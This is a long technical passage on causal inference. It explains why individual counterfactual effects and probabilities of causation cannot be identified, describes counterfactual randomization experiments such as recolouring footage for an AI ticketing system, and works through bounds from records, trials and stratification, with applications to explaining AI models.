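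Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026) found the same limit in *Computational Identifiability*. They trained neural networks on many simulated populations to see which effects the networks could learn to recover from 100 observations. A coin toss decided who got the treatment, so there was no confounding, but a hidden variable changed how much each person benefited. The networks recovered the average effect for people with given characteristics from every mix of data. They recovered individual effects only when the data included counterfactual pairs, which showed the same simulated person with and without the treatment. Pairs from an ordinary intervention, which matched a person with someone else who had the same observed characteristics, did not help and sometimes made the estimates worse.

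A failed search is weaker evidence than a proof. Even with counterfactual pairs, one network design explained 89% of the variation in individual effects and another explained only 47%, so the choice of network matters as well as the data. But the failed search is consistent with the XOR example, which has a proof.

### When the AI model is a known function

So far the analyst has had to treat the process that produces the outcome as hidden, but the owner of an AI model can run it on any input. Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, point out that a trained model under a fixed random seed is deterministic, and that seeing its prediction for a changed input takes only one more run. The consequences for the natural total effect below are derived from its definition and are not a published result.

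Let the outcome be Y = f(X₁, …, X_k), where f is known and the evidence includes the value of every input. Let z be the values of the inputs to redraw and w the actual values of the rest. The equation for Y contains no unobserved factor, so the observed outcome adds no information once the inputs are known.

Suppose first that the inputs do not affect one another. Redrawing some of them then leaves the others at w, and the effect is

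NTE(Z, Y | z, w) = f(z, w) − Σ_z' P(z') f(z', w).

The analyst can compute this without a trial. For each of many past records, the analyst inserts the record's values of Z into the present case and runs the model, then averages the results. Confounding between the inputs is not a problem, because it affects only how often each combination z' occurs, which the analyst can observe directly in the records.

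If the lender gives the analyst the program and the grade of every file, the analyst can compute each applicant's effect. For an approved borderline applicant with a guarantor, f returns "approve" with the guarantor and "refuse" without, so the effect is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. For a strong applicant the effect is 0. The average effect over all 45 approved applicants with guarantors is 1/6, the same value found earlier for an applicant whose file the analyst cannot see.

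In this setting, counterfactual Shapley values equal those of marginal SHAP, the version that runs the model on mixtures of actual and baseline values. The counterfactual method starts from the actual case and replaces its inputs one by one with those of a baseline case, while marginal SHAP starts from the baseline case and restores the actual inputs. If marginal SHAP restores them in the reverse order, it goes through the same mixtures and credits each input with the same change, so the two methods agree when averaged over all orders. Anyone explaining a deterministic model whose inputs do not affect one another can therefore use existing SHAP software, as long as it computes the marginal version.

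Things change when the inputs do affect one another. The formula becomes

NTE(Z, Y | z, w) = f(z, w) − Σ_z' P(z') E[f(z', W_z') | z, w],

where W_z' stands for the values the other inputs would have taken in this case if Z had been z'. The analyst can still run f, but doesn't know what to run it on. Suppose a lending program reads an applicant's income and savings. To find the effect of income, the analyst must know how much this applicant would have saved on a different income. The program can't supply that, because it is a fact about the applicant.

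In the XOR and coin models, for example, the outcome function is known, f(x₁, x₂) = x₂, but the effect of X₁ is still unknown because we don't know how X₂ would have changed if X₁ had been different.

The effect of Z can still be computed if no input in Z affects an input outside Z, because W_z' is then just w and the simpler formula applies. The lender's analyst can therefore compute the effect of savings alone and the joint effect of income and savings, but not the effect of income alone. The joint effect of all the inputs can always be computed, because there are no inputs outside the set. It equals the actual output minus the model's average output. However, there may be no way to determine how to divide it among the inputs, as with X₁ and X₂.

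The choice of variables matters for the same reason. Running an image classifier on new pixels is easy, but doing so doesn't tell us what this photograph would have looked like if the person had not been smiling.

Some AI models also choose their outputs partly at random, as chatbots usually do. If the operator records the random numbers, the analyst can treat them as another input and hold them fixed while changing the others. Otherwise, repeated runs show only how often each input leads to each output, which is the same kind of information a trial provides. Two mechanisms that produce the same frequencies can again give different effects.

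## Experiments that keep the natural value of the input, and the limit they meet

An ordinary randomized trial replaces the input's natural value with an assigned one. When a coin toss decides who gets counselling, the data don't record what the programme officer would have chosen, but a why-question is about people who naturally had a particular input. Some experiments randomize the input and also record its natural value. They can measure several counterfactual quantities directly, but not the one still needed to calculate the natural total effect.

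### Recolouring a car

The auditor of the speeding-ticket system suspects that it penalizes certain car colours. Colour (X) could affect the decision to issue a ticket (Y) in two ways. The system may have learned to associate red with speeding, or a red car may travel at a different speed (Z) because other drivers and pedestrians react to it. Unrecorded road obstacles affect the car's speed and also distort the video, which affects the ticket decision. The auditor assumes that no unrecorded factor affects the colour.

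If the auditor recruits drivers and gives each a car of a random colour, both the speed and the picture change. This ordinary trial measures only the total effect of colour. The auditor can instead use editing software to recolour the car at random in existing footage. The system then receives a random colour, while the car's real colour and speed stay the same. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, call this counterfactual randomization. Such an experiment records an input's natural value and randomizes only the value that later variables receive.

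Recolouring isolates the natural direct effect, which is the change in the ticket rate if the system saw red instead of blue while every car kept the speed it has when blue:

NDE = P(Y_{red, Z_blue} = 1) − P(Y_blue = 1).

Here Z_blue is itself a potential outcome, the speed of the car if it were blue. Suppose the system tickets 20% of blue cars, 28% of the same cars recoloured red, and 35% of cars when the auditor gives drivers red ones. Seeing red then adds 8 percentage points, and the change in speed adds the other 7. (The formula printed in the 2026 paper by Raghavan and Bareinboim subtracts the 35% instead of the 20%, apparently by a slip.)

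The first term of the formula follows from the recoloured footage in three lines:

- P(Y_{red, Z} = 1 | X = blue) is the ticket rate the auditor measures for blue cars shown as red.
- It equals P(Y_{red, Z_blue} = 1 | X = blue), because the actual speed of a blue car is its speed when blue.
- That equals P(Y_{red, Z_blue} = 1), because colour shares no hidden causes with speed or tickets.

The last line would fail if, say, reckless drivers preferred red. The auditor could then measure the same term by assigning blue cars at random and also recolouring the footage, without assuming anything about who buys which colour.

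No set of ordinary trials could replace the recolouring. Suppose half of the roads have an obstacle, blue cars speed only where there is none, and red cars never speed. System A tickets fast red cars on clear roads, and system B tickets fast red cars on roads with an obstacle. If the auditor makes drivers speed in red cars, both systems ticket half of them. They also behave alike in every other ordinary trial and in the records. But if the auditor recolours the blue cars, system A tickets half of them and system B tickets none, so the natural direct effect is 0.5 for A and 0 for B.

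### When such an experiment is possible

Raghavan and Bareinboim, in *Counterfactual Realizability and Decision-Making*, describe two situations that allow counterfactual randomization.

In some settings, an experimenter can record the natural choice before overriding it. For example, the programme officer writes down a decision about each participant, and then a coin toss determines what the participant actually receives. For a yes-or-no input, this gives no more information than the subtraction in the previous section, but it also works with three or more options, where the subtraction usually fails. If the officer chooses between no counselling, group sessions and individual sessions, the experiment shows how the people the officer chose for each option fare under all three.

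The recorded choice has to be the one the officer would really have made. An officer who knows that chance will override the decision may give it less thought, and the experiment would then describe the wrong groups.

People can also record their own inclinations. In an example from Raghavan and Bareinboim, a social-media user wants to stay within a daily limit, while the platform exploits her hidden preferences. She succeeds on 65% of days if she uses whichever device she feels like using, and on 70% if she picks one at random. If she notes her inclination each evening and learns which device works best for it, she succeeds on 75%.

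The other possibility is to intercept the input on its way to the outcome, as the recolouring does. The experimenter must be able to alter something that carries all of the input's direct influence. The pixels qualify only if they reveal the car's real colour unambiguously and the system responds to nothing in them except the colour they show. If the system also reacted to traces of the editing, the auditor would measure that reaction too.

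Studies of discrimination have used names on job applications for the same purpose. Changing the name changes the race that the reader perceives, if nothing else in the application indicates race. That assumption is easier to defend for a standardized form than for a personal letter.

An experiment can even give different values of an input to the different models that read it. Raghavan and Bareinboim imagine a college that uses one model to decide admission and another to decide financial aid. The college wants applicants who are admitted without aid to get the same aid decision whatever their race. To check this, it sends the same application to the two models under different names. In 1,000 simulations, nearly half of the classifiers trained with fairness measures from ordinary trials missed this target by more than five percentage points, while those trained with the counterfactual measure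 nearly always met it.

An experimenter can't bypass an intermediate variable. If colour influenced tickets only through speed, the auditor would have no direct influence to intercept.

### Which distributions an experiment can sample

A distribution is realizable if somebody could in principle draw samples from it by physical experiment. For a counterfactual distribution, this means measuring all its terms on the same unit. The 2025 paper derives the limits from the single assumption that a unit can pass through each causal mechanism only once. A doctor can't give a patient a drug, note the reaction, and then observe how the same patient would have reacted without it. Even with an antidote, the patient may have developed a tolerance.

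Whether a distribution is realizable depends on its counterfactual ancestors, the variables that must take particular values for its terms to occur. The ancestors of Y_x are Y itself and every variable that still has a directed path to Y after the arrows leaving X are deleted from the causal diagram. Each of these variables that X influences gets the subscript x. In the speeding ticket example, the ancestors of Y_x are Y_x and Z_x, because whether a car would get a ticket if it were colour x depends on the speed it would have with that colour.

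We then combine the lists for all the terms in the distribution. The distribution is realizable only if no variable appears under two different regimes, such as Z and Z_x. This condition is also sufficient if the experimenter can set each input separately for each variable it directly affects.

In the counselling programme, X affects Y directly and hidden factors affect both. To learn how participants with natural choice x' would have fared under x, we need P(y_x, x'). Its ancestors are Y_x and X, so each variable appears only once, and we can estimate it with the experiment in which the officer first writes down a decision. To explain why a participant had outcome y', we need P(y_x, x', y'). Its ancestors are Y_x, X and Y, so the outcome appears both as it was and as it would have been under x, and measuring both would require sending one participant through the same six months twice.

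The fundamental problem of causal inference is a special case that concerns two potential outcomes of the same variable. The test is more precise because it also covers potential outcomes of different variables under different regimes. The college can measure the admission decision under one name together with the aid decision under another, but not if both models used a shared score computed from the application, because that score would have to take its values under both names at once.

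A clash can also arise before the outcome enters the evidence. For the speeding tickets, suppose the auditor wants to know how a driver would have fared in a car of colour x:

| Evidence about the driver | Counterfactual ancestors | Realizable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Y_x, Z_x | yes |
| Car colour | Y_x, Z_x, X | yes |
| Car colour and speed | Y_x, Z_x, X, Z | no, Z clashes with Z_x |
| Car colour and ticket | Y_x, Z_x, X, Z, Y | no, Y clashes with Y_x and Z with Z_x |

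In the third row, the auditor knows how fast the driver went in a blue car but needs to know how fast the same driver would have gone in a red one. Recolouring doesn't help, because it keeps the speed at its old value. The clash disappears if the inputs to redraw include speed, because the auditor then sets the speed and no longer needs Z_x. But once the evidence includes the ticket, Y clashes with its counterfactual version whichever inputs the auditor redraws.

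Yang and Bareinboim's *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* places these distributions between Pearl's levels of doing and imagining. Its layer 2.25 covers experiments in which everything that depends on the input receives the same new value, as when a coin toss replaces the officer's decision. Layer 2.5 adds experiments that send different values to different variables, such as the recolouring and the two names.

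### How the identification algorithm works

A quantity that an analyst has not sampled may still follow from other data. In 2021 Correa and colleagues gave an algorithm that decides when a counterfactual follows from records and ordinary trials. The 2026 paper by Raghavan and Bareinboim extends it to data from counterfactual randomization. The analyst supplies a causal diagram, the quantity of interest and a list of the available data sets, each labelled with the interventions behind it. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

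1. It simplifies the quantity. It replaces nested terms such as Y_{red, Z_blue} with sums of simple ones, removes subscripts that make no difference, and returns zero if the terms contradict each other.
2. It adds all the counterfactual ancestors, and rewrites each term so that its subscripts are the values of its direct causes.
3. It splits the result into pieces. Terms belong to the same piece if a chain of two-headed arrows, which stand for hidden common causes, connects their variables.
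4. It rewrites and splits each available data set in the same way.
5. It looks for each required piece inside a piece of the data, and tries to extract it by summing over the terms it doesn't need and splitting again.
6. If it finds every piece, it multiplies them and sums over the added ancestors. If even one is missing, it reports failure.

For the first term of the natural direct effect, the first step gives a sum over speeds z of P(Y_{red, z} = 1, Z_blue = z). Speed and ticket share a hidden cause, so this probability is a single piece. The 2021 algorithm would stop here because the piece mixes red and blue. But the recoloured footage of blue cars gives P(X = blue, Z_blue = z, Y_{red, z} = 1). Nothing hidden affects colour, so this is the product of P(X = blue) and the piece we need. Dividing by the share of blue cars and summing over speeds gives the same answer as the three lines above.

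During the extraction in step 5, the algorithm can sum over a variable unless a remaining term has that variable's value as its subscript. Records of counselling give P(X = x, Y_x = y), where the two x's are always the same. Summing over X would change the subscript too, so the sum would be the overall success rate, not the success rate under x. This is the problem of confounding. Counterfactual randomization gives P(X = x', Y_x = y) for every combination of x and x', so summing over x' gives P(Y_x = y), the success rate under x.

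Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that the algorithm is complete, meaning it fails only when the data and the diagram don't identify the quantity. Whenever a piece is missing, they can construct two models with the same diagram that produce the same available data but give different values for the quantity. The algorithm's running time grows polynomially with the size of the diagram.

The algorithm takes the diagram as given. Records alone generally can't show that the diagram is correct, because models with different diagrams can produce the same records. Experiments can narrow down which diagrams are possible.

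### A limit that holds in every diagram

Records and ordinary trials can identify some quantities that nobody has measured, so one might hope that data from counterfactual randomization would identify even more, including quantities that no experiment can sample.

Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that if a quantity is not realizable in a given diagram, no combination of records, trials and counterfactual randomization can identify it in that diagram. Each layer up to 2.5 contains some quantities that can be identified from lower layers in some diagram, but no quantity beyond layer 2.5 can be identified this way.

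The proof follows from the algorithm. The ancestors of a quantity that is not realizable include some variable under two regimes, such as Y and Y_x. Both versions depend on the same hidden factors, so step 3 puts them in the same piece. Every data set the analyst could collect is realizable and therefore contains at most one version of each variable. Step 5 can never find the piece in the data, so the algorithm fails. Because the algorithm is complete, its failure means that the quantity is not identified.

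The two models behind this failure generalize the trader and coin example from the previous section. In that example, the two potential outcomes are always equal in one model and always opposite in the other, so only someone who saw both outcomes together could tell the models apart. For larger pieces, the proof constructs variables whose sum is always even in one model and always odd in the other, while any smaller part of the piece looks like random coin tosses.

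When the input has two values, the only unknown in the formula for the natural total effect is P(y_x | x', y'), which fails the test. Noting the officer's choice, recolouring footage or sending out applications under two names therefore can't determine it. The same holds for the joint effect of several inputs, because Y still clashes with its counterfactual version. The counterfactual Shapley values of the inputs add up to that joint effect, so data can't determine all of them either.

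Dividing by the probability of the evidence doesn't make the answer to a why-question identifiable. The evidence consists of observed facts, so records already give its probability, P(x', y'). If an analyst could identify P(y_x | x', y'), multiplying it by P(x', y') would identify the joint probability, which the theorem rules out. Conditioning does help in some other cases. Correa and colleagues show that a conditional probability can be identified even when the corresponding joint probability cannot. In their example, a treatment works entirely through an intermediate variable, as the serum works through its level in the blood. If we condition on the level a patient would have had on the lower dose, the chance of recovery follows from records, because the dose no longer matters once the level is known.

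Raghavan and Bareinboim also describe their result as a duality: a quantity is identified if and only if experiments could in principle sample it. Their theorem is the "only if" part; the "if" is nearly trivial, since a quantity that somebody has sampled is already among the data. But a realizable quantity doesn't always follow from the data at hand. For example, the college's combination of an admission decision under one name and an aid decision under another is realizable. If hidden biases affect both decisions, though, ordinary trials don't identify it, so the college has to run the experiment with two names.

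### Inputs with more than two values

The theorem is about single probabilities, while the natural total effect is a weighted sum of them. A sum can be known even when its terms are not. For example, we may not know each horse's chance of winning a race, but we know that the chances add up to one. Extending the theorem to the natural total effect therefore requires a further argument when the input has three or more values, and the paper doesn't give one.

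Suppose again that 20% of participants get no counselling, 30% get group sessions and 50% get individual sessions. Consider two equally common types of participant who naturally get no counselling. In the table, 1 means success.

| | No counselling (observed) | Group sessions | Individual sessions, model 1 | Individual sessions, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Type B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

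The two models differ only in the column for individual sessions, where the types' outcomes are swapped. Every realizable experiment shows one column at a time for people with a given natural choice. In each column of both models, half of these people succeed, so no such experiment can tell the models apart. Yet the natural total effect differs for someone who got no counselling and failed, who must be type A. In model 1, a redraw would have brought this person success with probability 0.5, so the effect is −0.5. In model 2, a redraw would also have led to failure, so the effect is 0.

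The same swap works for any number of input values. For one value x that the case didn't have, we exchange the outcomes under x between some units that match the evidence and some that had the same input but a different outcome. The distribution of Y_x among all units with the case's input stays the same, so no experiment detects the exchange. Only one term of the sum changes, so the sum changes too.

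Adding variables between the input and the outcome doesn't prevent this, because the diagram allows models in which those variables have almost no effect on the outcome. If the input affects the outcome only through such variables, they can pass its influence along almost unchanged, and the swap takes place at the first of them.

### What the theorem assumes

Raghavan and Bareinboim assume that all observed variables take finitely many values, so a measurement such as blood pressure has to be divided into ranges before the theorem applies as stated. Making the ranges finer does not remove the limit, and neither does enlarging a trial. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), which restates the test for realizability, allows the hidden variables to have any distribution.

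They also assume that no combination of values has probability zero in any distribution. This excludes some cases in which the data would determine the effect exactly. For example, if an experiment showed that everyone the officer doesn't send to counselling would succeed with it, then those who failed without it would have succeeded with it, and we would know their natural total effect.

More importantly for practice, the theorem assumes nothing about the form of the equations. The diagram doesn't specify whether counselling can ever do harm or whether its effect is the same for everyone. If an analyst is willing to make assumptions about such things, the theorem no longer applies.

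The rule that a unit passes through each mechanism only once fits patients better than software. If a deterministic lending program processes the same application with and without the guarantor, an analyst can observe both potential outcomes, even without ever seeing the rest of the file. The theorem does not count such data as realizable.

Raghavan and Bareinboim say the limit is relevant to explainable AI. In that field, it matters most when the input affects something outside the program, as a car's colour may affect its speed.

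## Bounds on the part that cannot be recovered

No experiment can determine the missing probability exactly, but data can rule out many values. For an approved loan applicant with a guarantor, records and a trial together show that the guarantor's effect is between 0.17 and 0.22, and the true value is 0.17. In other cases, the same kinds of data rule out nothing. How much they rule out depends on how common each outcome is and which experiments the analyst has run.

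### How much two groups must overlap

Suppose 60 of 100 people own a bicycle and 70 own a car. Only 40 people have no bicycle, so at least 30 of the car owners must have one. At most 60 people can own both. For any two events A and B,

max{0, P(A) + P(B) − 1} ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min{P(A), P(B)}.

Nobody can improve on these limits without knowing more about how A and B are related.

The records show that the program approved 45 of the 50 loan applicants who have a guarantor. The trial, combined with the records, shows that it would have refused 20 of the 50 if they had had no guarantor. At most 5 of those 20 can be people whom the program refused anyway, so between 15 and 20 of them are among the 45 it approved. The probability of necessity therefore lies between 15/45 and 20/45. Multiplying by 0.5, the share of applicants without a guarantor, gives a range of 0.17 to 0.22.

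In general, let the case have input x' and outcome y'. Write q for P(y' | x'), the share of cases with that input that had that outcome. Write p for P(y_x | x'), the share of the same cases that would have had outcome y under input x. Applying the overlap rule within this group and dividing by q gives

max{0, (p + q − 1)/q} ≤ P(y_x | x', y') ≤ min{1, p/q}.

The gap between the two limits is the smallest of p, 1 − p, q and 1 − q, divided by q. It is narrow if nearly everyone in the group had the observed outcome, or if nearly everyone would share one outcome under the other input and the observed outcome is not rare. The limits are 0 and 1, the widest possible, if the observed outcome is rarer than either outcome would be under the other input.

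Alice's flu is a case of this kind. Among vaccinated people, 1% fall ill, while 91% would fall ill without the shot and 9% would not. The missing probability can be anything from 0 to 1, so the effect of the shot can be anything from 0 to 0.9. Lee and colleagues could give the shot a value of exactly 0 only because they had written the model themselves.

If the outcome is a number such as blood pressure, the formula for the effect uses an average instead of a probability. Suppose that under another dose, a group of patients would have readings spread evenly between 100 and 150, and that a fifth of the group match the evidence. Under the other dose, those matching patients' average reading is at least 105, the average of the lowest fifth, and at most 145, the average of the highest fifth. If the evidence were so precise that only one patient in a hundred matched it, the bounds would widen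 to almost the whole range from 100 to 150.

### Bounds from records, trials and counterfactual randomization

Raghavan and Bareinboim derive bounds for the simplest diagram with confounding, in which X affects Y and hidden factors affect both. They consider three collections of data, each containing the one before.

With records alone, p is unknown and the missing probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

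With a trial as well, the analyst knows P(y_x), the rate of outcome y if everyone had input x. Raghavan and Bareinboim use the overlap rule twice. They first apply it to the people who naturally have x' and the people who would have outcome y under x, which gives

max{0, (P(y_x) + P(x') − 1)/P(x')} ≤ p ≤ min{1, P(y_x)/P(x')}.

They then put the smallest possible p into the lower limit of the earlier formula and the largest into its upper limit.

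With counterfactual randomization, the analyst knows p itself, and the earlier formula applies as it stands.

One example is a participant in the rehabilitation programme who had no counselling and did not succeed. Counselling would bring success to 22.5% of all participants, and only 15% naturally go without it. Under the two-step method, both p and the missing probability can be anything from 0 to 1. Counterfactual randomization shows that p is 0.65. Since q is also 0.65, the missing probability is at least (0.65 + 0.65 − 1)/0.65 ≈ 0.46 and at most 1.

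The officer sends 85% of participants to counselling, so the natural total effect for this participant is negative, between −0.85 and −0.39. If the officer's decision were redrawn at random for everyone in this position, at least 39% of them would succeed.

The same calculation for all four kinds of participant gives:

| Decision and result | Chance of success under the other decision | Natural total effect |
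|---|---|---|
| No counselling, failed | 0.46 to 1 | −0.85 to −0.39 |
| No counselling, succeeded | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.85 |
| Counselling, failed | 0.59 to 0.76 | −0.11 to −0.09 |
| Counselling, succeeded | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.15 |

The data don't explain the successes, because success was less common than failure in both groups. The range for failures after counselling is very narrow, partly because failure was so common in that group and partly because a redraw would change the decision only 15% of the time.

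The values in different rows depend on each other. Among people without counselling, the more failures counselling would have prevented, the more successes it would have undone. An analyst who explains many cases from the same data therefore can't choose each case's value separately.

### Whether the extra experiment narrows the range

For a yes-or-no input, records and a trial already determine p by subtraction, so counterfactual randomization can't add anything. Raghavan and Bareinboim nevertheless present the narrower range as a gain from it, writing that using only records and trials "gives us loose bounds".

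Tian and Pearl published the correct bounds for this case in 2000:

max{0, (P(y_x) − P(y))/P(x', y')} ≤ P(y_x | x', y') ≤ min{1, (P(y_x) − P(x, y))/P(x', y')}.

For the participant without counselling who failed, the lower limit is (0.225 − 0.18)/0.0975 = 0.46 and the upper limit is (0.225 − 0.1275)/0.0975 = 1. Raghavan and Bareinboim obtain the same range with the extra experiment.

The lemma for records plus a trial includes the claim that its bounds are tight, meaning that any narrower range would exclude some model that fits the data. The proof doesn't establish this, because it bounds p using only P(y_x) and P(x'). It doesn't use P(x, y), the share of people who had input x and outcome y, which is also available from the records.

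In the rehabilitation programme, the proof allows every value of p from 0 to 1, although the records and the trial together determine that p is 0.65. The lemma's bounds are valid but wider than necessary.

A second calculation in the same paper looks like a gain for the same reason. Raghavan and Bareinboim assign a benefit score to each type of participant, such as those who would succeed only with counselling, and estimate the average benefit of counselling. Using records and a trial, they put the average between −1.3 and 1.6 for the whole population, so counselling may or may not be worthwhile. Using counterfactual randomization, they put it between 5.7 and 11.6 for people the officer would not send to counselling, and between −2.5 and −0.1 for people the officer would send. The best policy is therefore the opposite of the officer's choice.

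That conclusion is useful, but the weighted average of the two group ranges runs from −1.27 to 1.66, almost the same as the range for the whole population. The improvement comes from looking at the groups separately, which is also possible with the records and the ordinary trial. To follow the policy, the programme would still have to ask the officer about each new participant.

### A gain with three input values

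With three or more input values, the subtraction no longer determines p, but counterfactual randomization can narrow its range. Suppose that of 300 participants, 100 get no counselling, 100 get group sessions and 100 get individual sessions. Half of those with individual sessions succeed, as do half of those without counselling. A trial shows that 150 of the 300 would succeed if all had individual sessions.

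Of the 150 successes in the trial, 50 were people who had individual sessions anyway. The other 100 come from the remaining 200 participants. These 100 could include all 50 of the people who failed without counselling, or none of them, so the missing probability for those 50 people lies between 0 and 1.

Now suppose counterfactual randomization shows that 80 of the 100 people without counselling would succeed with individual sessions. At most 50 of these 80 succeeded without counselling, so at least 30 of the 50 who failed would have succeeded with individual sessions. The range therefore narrows to between 0.6 and 1.

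The natural total effect also depends on how this person would have done with group sessions. If nothing is known about that, the effect lies between −0.67 and −0.2. Before the experiment, it could have been anywhere from −0.67 to 0. The ranges for the two kinds of session add up because nothing in the data links a person's result under one kind to their result under the other.

To be sure that the gain is real, we need to know that the bounds from the trial were as narrow as possible. Shu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Identification of Probabilities of Causation*, gave formulas for any number of input and outcome values and proved them valid. They could confirm that the bounds were tight only for three and four values, by computer. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, then proved it for every number of values. For the missing probability, the limits are

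- lower: max{0, (P(y_x) − P(x, y) + P(x', y') − (1 − P(x)))/P(x', y')}
- upper: min{1, (P(y_x) − P(x, y))/P(x', y')}

This is the same overlap rule, applied to everyone who did not have input x. If the input has only two values, they all had x', and the formula reduces to Tian and Pearl's.

The formulas also cover questions about several potential outcomes of the same person, which matter for the variance that Lee and colleagues report alongside each counterfactual Shapley value. In an example from Shu and colleagues, doctors ask how many patients with high blood pressure would do well on one treatment, badly on a second and moderately on a third. No study could observe this whole pattern in any one patient. The doctors have a trial with 900 patients and records of 900 others who chose their own treatment. In the records, 529 patients had a result that fits the pattern for the treatment they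 took. Nobody else can fit the pattern, so the share is at most 529/900, or 58.8%. The lower limit is 50.9%, so more than half of all patients respond in this way.

### A range that shrinks to a point

Sometimes the lower and upper bounds coincide. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over the death of Mr. A, who chose to take a drug. In a clinical trial, 1.6% of patients died with the drug and 1.4% died without it. Among 2,000 patients who chose for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 who took the drug died, as did 28 of the 1,000 who did not take it.

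The drug killed both of the users who died, although the manufacturer points to the small difference in the trial. If none of the 2,000 patients had taken the drug, 1.4% of them, or 28 people, would have died. The records already contain 28 deaths among people who did not take it, so none of those who took it would have died without it. The probability of necessity is therefore 1, and the natural total effect is 0.5 because half of the patients took the drug. This does not contradict Raghavan and Bareinboim's theorem, which assumes that no combination of values has probability zero.

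Tian and Pearl point out that they contrived the numbers, and that the conclusion holds only "barring sample errors". One more death among 1,000 patients in the trial could overturn it by raising the death rate without the drug from 1.4% to 1.5%. Then 30 of the 2,000 would have died without the drug, including 2 who took it. Those could be the 2 who did die or 2 others, so the court would know only that the probability of necessity is between 0 and 1.

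A patient who survived without the drug might instead ask how risky it would be to start taking it. If all 2,000 patients took the drug, 32 would die. Two of them are among those who chose it, which leaves 30 among the 1,000 who did not. Since 28 of those 1,000 died without it, between 2 and 30 of the 972 survivors would have died with the drug, a risk of between 0.2% and 3.1%. The upper limit is almost twice the 1.6% estimated from the trial alone.

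### Bounds without confounding

If no hidden factor affects both the input and the outcome, people with different inputs are otherwise alike. The share p is then P(y | x), which we can calculate from the records, and neither a trial nor counterfactual randomization narrows the range further.

Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2022), in *Bounding Causes of Effects With Mediators*, describe a medicine that raises the share of healthy schoolchildren from one third to two thirds. Ann took it and is healthy. The medicine may help two children in three and harm the other one, in which case it certainly helped Ann. It may instead help one child in three and make no difference to the others, in which case half of the healthy children who took it would have been healthy anyway. So the probability that it helped Ann lies between 0.5 and 1. If half of all children take the medicine, its natural total effect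 for her lies between 0.25 and 0.5.

Without confounding, the lower bound on the probability of necessity is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk. The relative risk is the rate of the outcome with the input divided by the rate without it. Courts have often required a relative risk above 2 before holding a defendant responsible. Tian and Pearl show that this rule is cautious, because a relative risk above 2 guarantees a probability of necessity above one half, but the probability can also exceed one half when the relative risk is lower.

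### Observing the steps in between

An investigator might hope to learn more by checking the steps between the input and the outcome, such as whether Ann swallowed the medicine, whether it reached her blood, and whether the infection cleared. Dawid and colleagues calculate how much such observations can help under favourable conditions, where there is no confounding, each step affects only the next, and the investigator knows exactly how likely each step is given the one before.

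The improvement is usually modest because dividing the process into more steps makes each causal link more certain but also adds links that could have failed. If every step works in the same way and the investigator observes a favourable result at each one, the lower limit for Ann rises from 0.5 as the number of steps grows, but never exceeds about 0.58. With five steps, the probability that each caused the next is at least 0.89. But the medicine helped Ann only if all five links held, and 0.89 to the fifth power is about 0.56.

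One arrangement gives a higher lower limit. Suppose children can get the medicine only by prescription, and it cures everyone who takes it and would otherwise be sick. A doctor prescribed it for Ann, and she took it. Without the prescription, she would not have had the medicine, and her probability of being healthy would have been one third. The probability that the prescription caused her recovery is therefore exactly two thirds. Dawid and colleagues prove that, for a medicine with these overall success rates, no observations along such a chain can raise the lower limit further.

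Unfavourable observations can be more decisive. If a doctor prescribed the medicine but a child never took it, the prescription had no effect on that child's health, because the child would not have taken the medicine without a prescription either. The probability of causation is then exactly 0.

### Dividing the population into smaller groups

Information about what people were like before the input took its value can narrow the range further. Suppose that, of the 300 participants without counselling, 150 are new to the programme and 150 are returning, and that a trial gives results for each group. The numbers are invented, but they add up to the same totals as before.

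| | First-time | Returning | All 300, not divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded without counselling | 15 | 90 | 105 |
| Failed without counselling | 135 | 60 | 195 |
| Would succeed with counselling | 120 | 75 | 195 |
| Failures that counselling would have prevented | 105 to 120 | 0 to 60 | 90 to 195 |

Adding the two groups gives a range from 105 to 180, which is narrower at both ends than the undivided range. The missing probability is between 0.78 and 0.89 for a first-time participant who failed, but still between 0 and 1 for a returning participant who failed, so the extra information helps explain only some failures.

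Kuroki (2012) derived narrower bounds from such measurements in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) reports bounds that Kuroki and Cai calculated for a study of 192 breast-cancer patients, on the share of patients for whom the outcome would occur with the input but not without it. Dividing the patients into groups lowered the upper limit from 0.237 to 0.168 but left the lower limit at 0. Other bounds use background information or intermediate steps, and *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge* (2026) extends these to inputs and outcomes with many values.

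The input must not affect which group a person is in. If counselling changed whether a participant found a job, for example, dividing people by whether they had a job would mix the effects of counselling with differences between people. Smaller groups also make each rate less certain as the range narrows, because each rate is estimated from fewer people.

### Finding the limits by computer

Most diagrams have no ready-made formula for the limits, so analysts compute them numerically. For a yes-or-no input and outcome, Tian and Pearl sort the population into eight kinds of case, according to the input and the two potential outcomes. The shares of the eight kinds must add up to one and reproduce the records and the trial. A linear program, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value under such conditions, then gives the exact limits. The number of kinds grows quickly as the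 input and outcome take more values. When each has n values, Shu and Li put the number at n^n × n, which is 15,625 for five values and 100 billion for ten.

Larger diagrams usually imply that some hidden factors are independent. This means multiplying unknown shares together, so a linear program no longer suffices. Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, proved that if the observed variables take finitely many values, an analyst can assume that the hidden ones do too, without excluding any possible answer. Finding the bounds then becomes a polynomial program, which has an exact solution but can be very slow to solve.

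Another method uses neural causal models, which Kevin Xia, Yushu Pan and Elias Bareinboim applied to counterfactual questions in 2022. A neural causal model is a structural causal model whose functions are neural networks, connected as the diagram requires. The analyst trains two of them to reproduce the same data, while making the answer to the question as small as possible in one and as large as possible in the other. If both reproduce the data exactly, both answers are possible. But training may not find the most extreme answers, so the true value may lie outside the range between them.

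Zhang and colleagues also developed a sampling method, which Raghavan and Bareinboim use in their simulations. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all models that fit the diagram, and updates it with the data. It then draws many models from the updated distribution and computes the answer in each. A 95% credible interval contains the answers of 95% of the models drawn.

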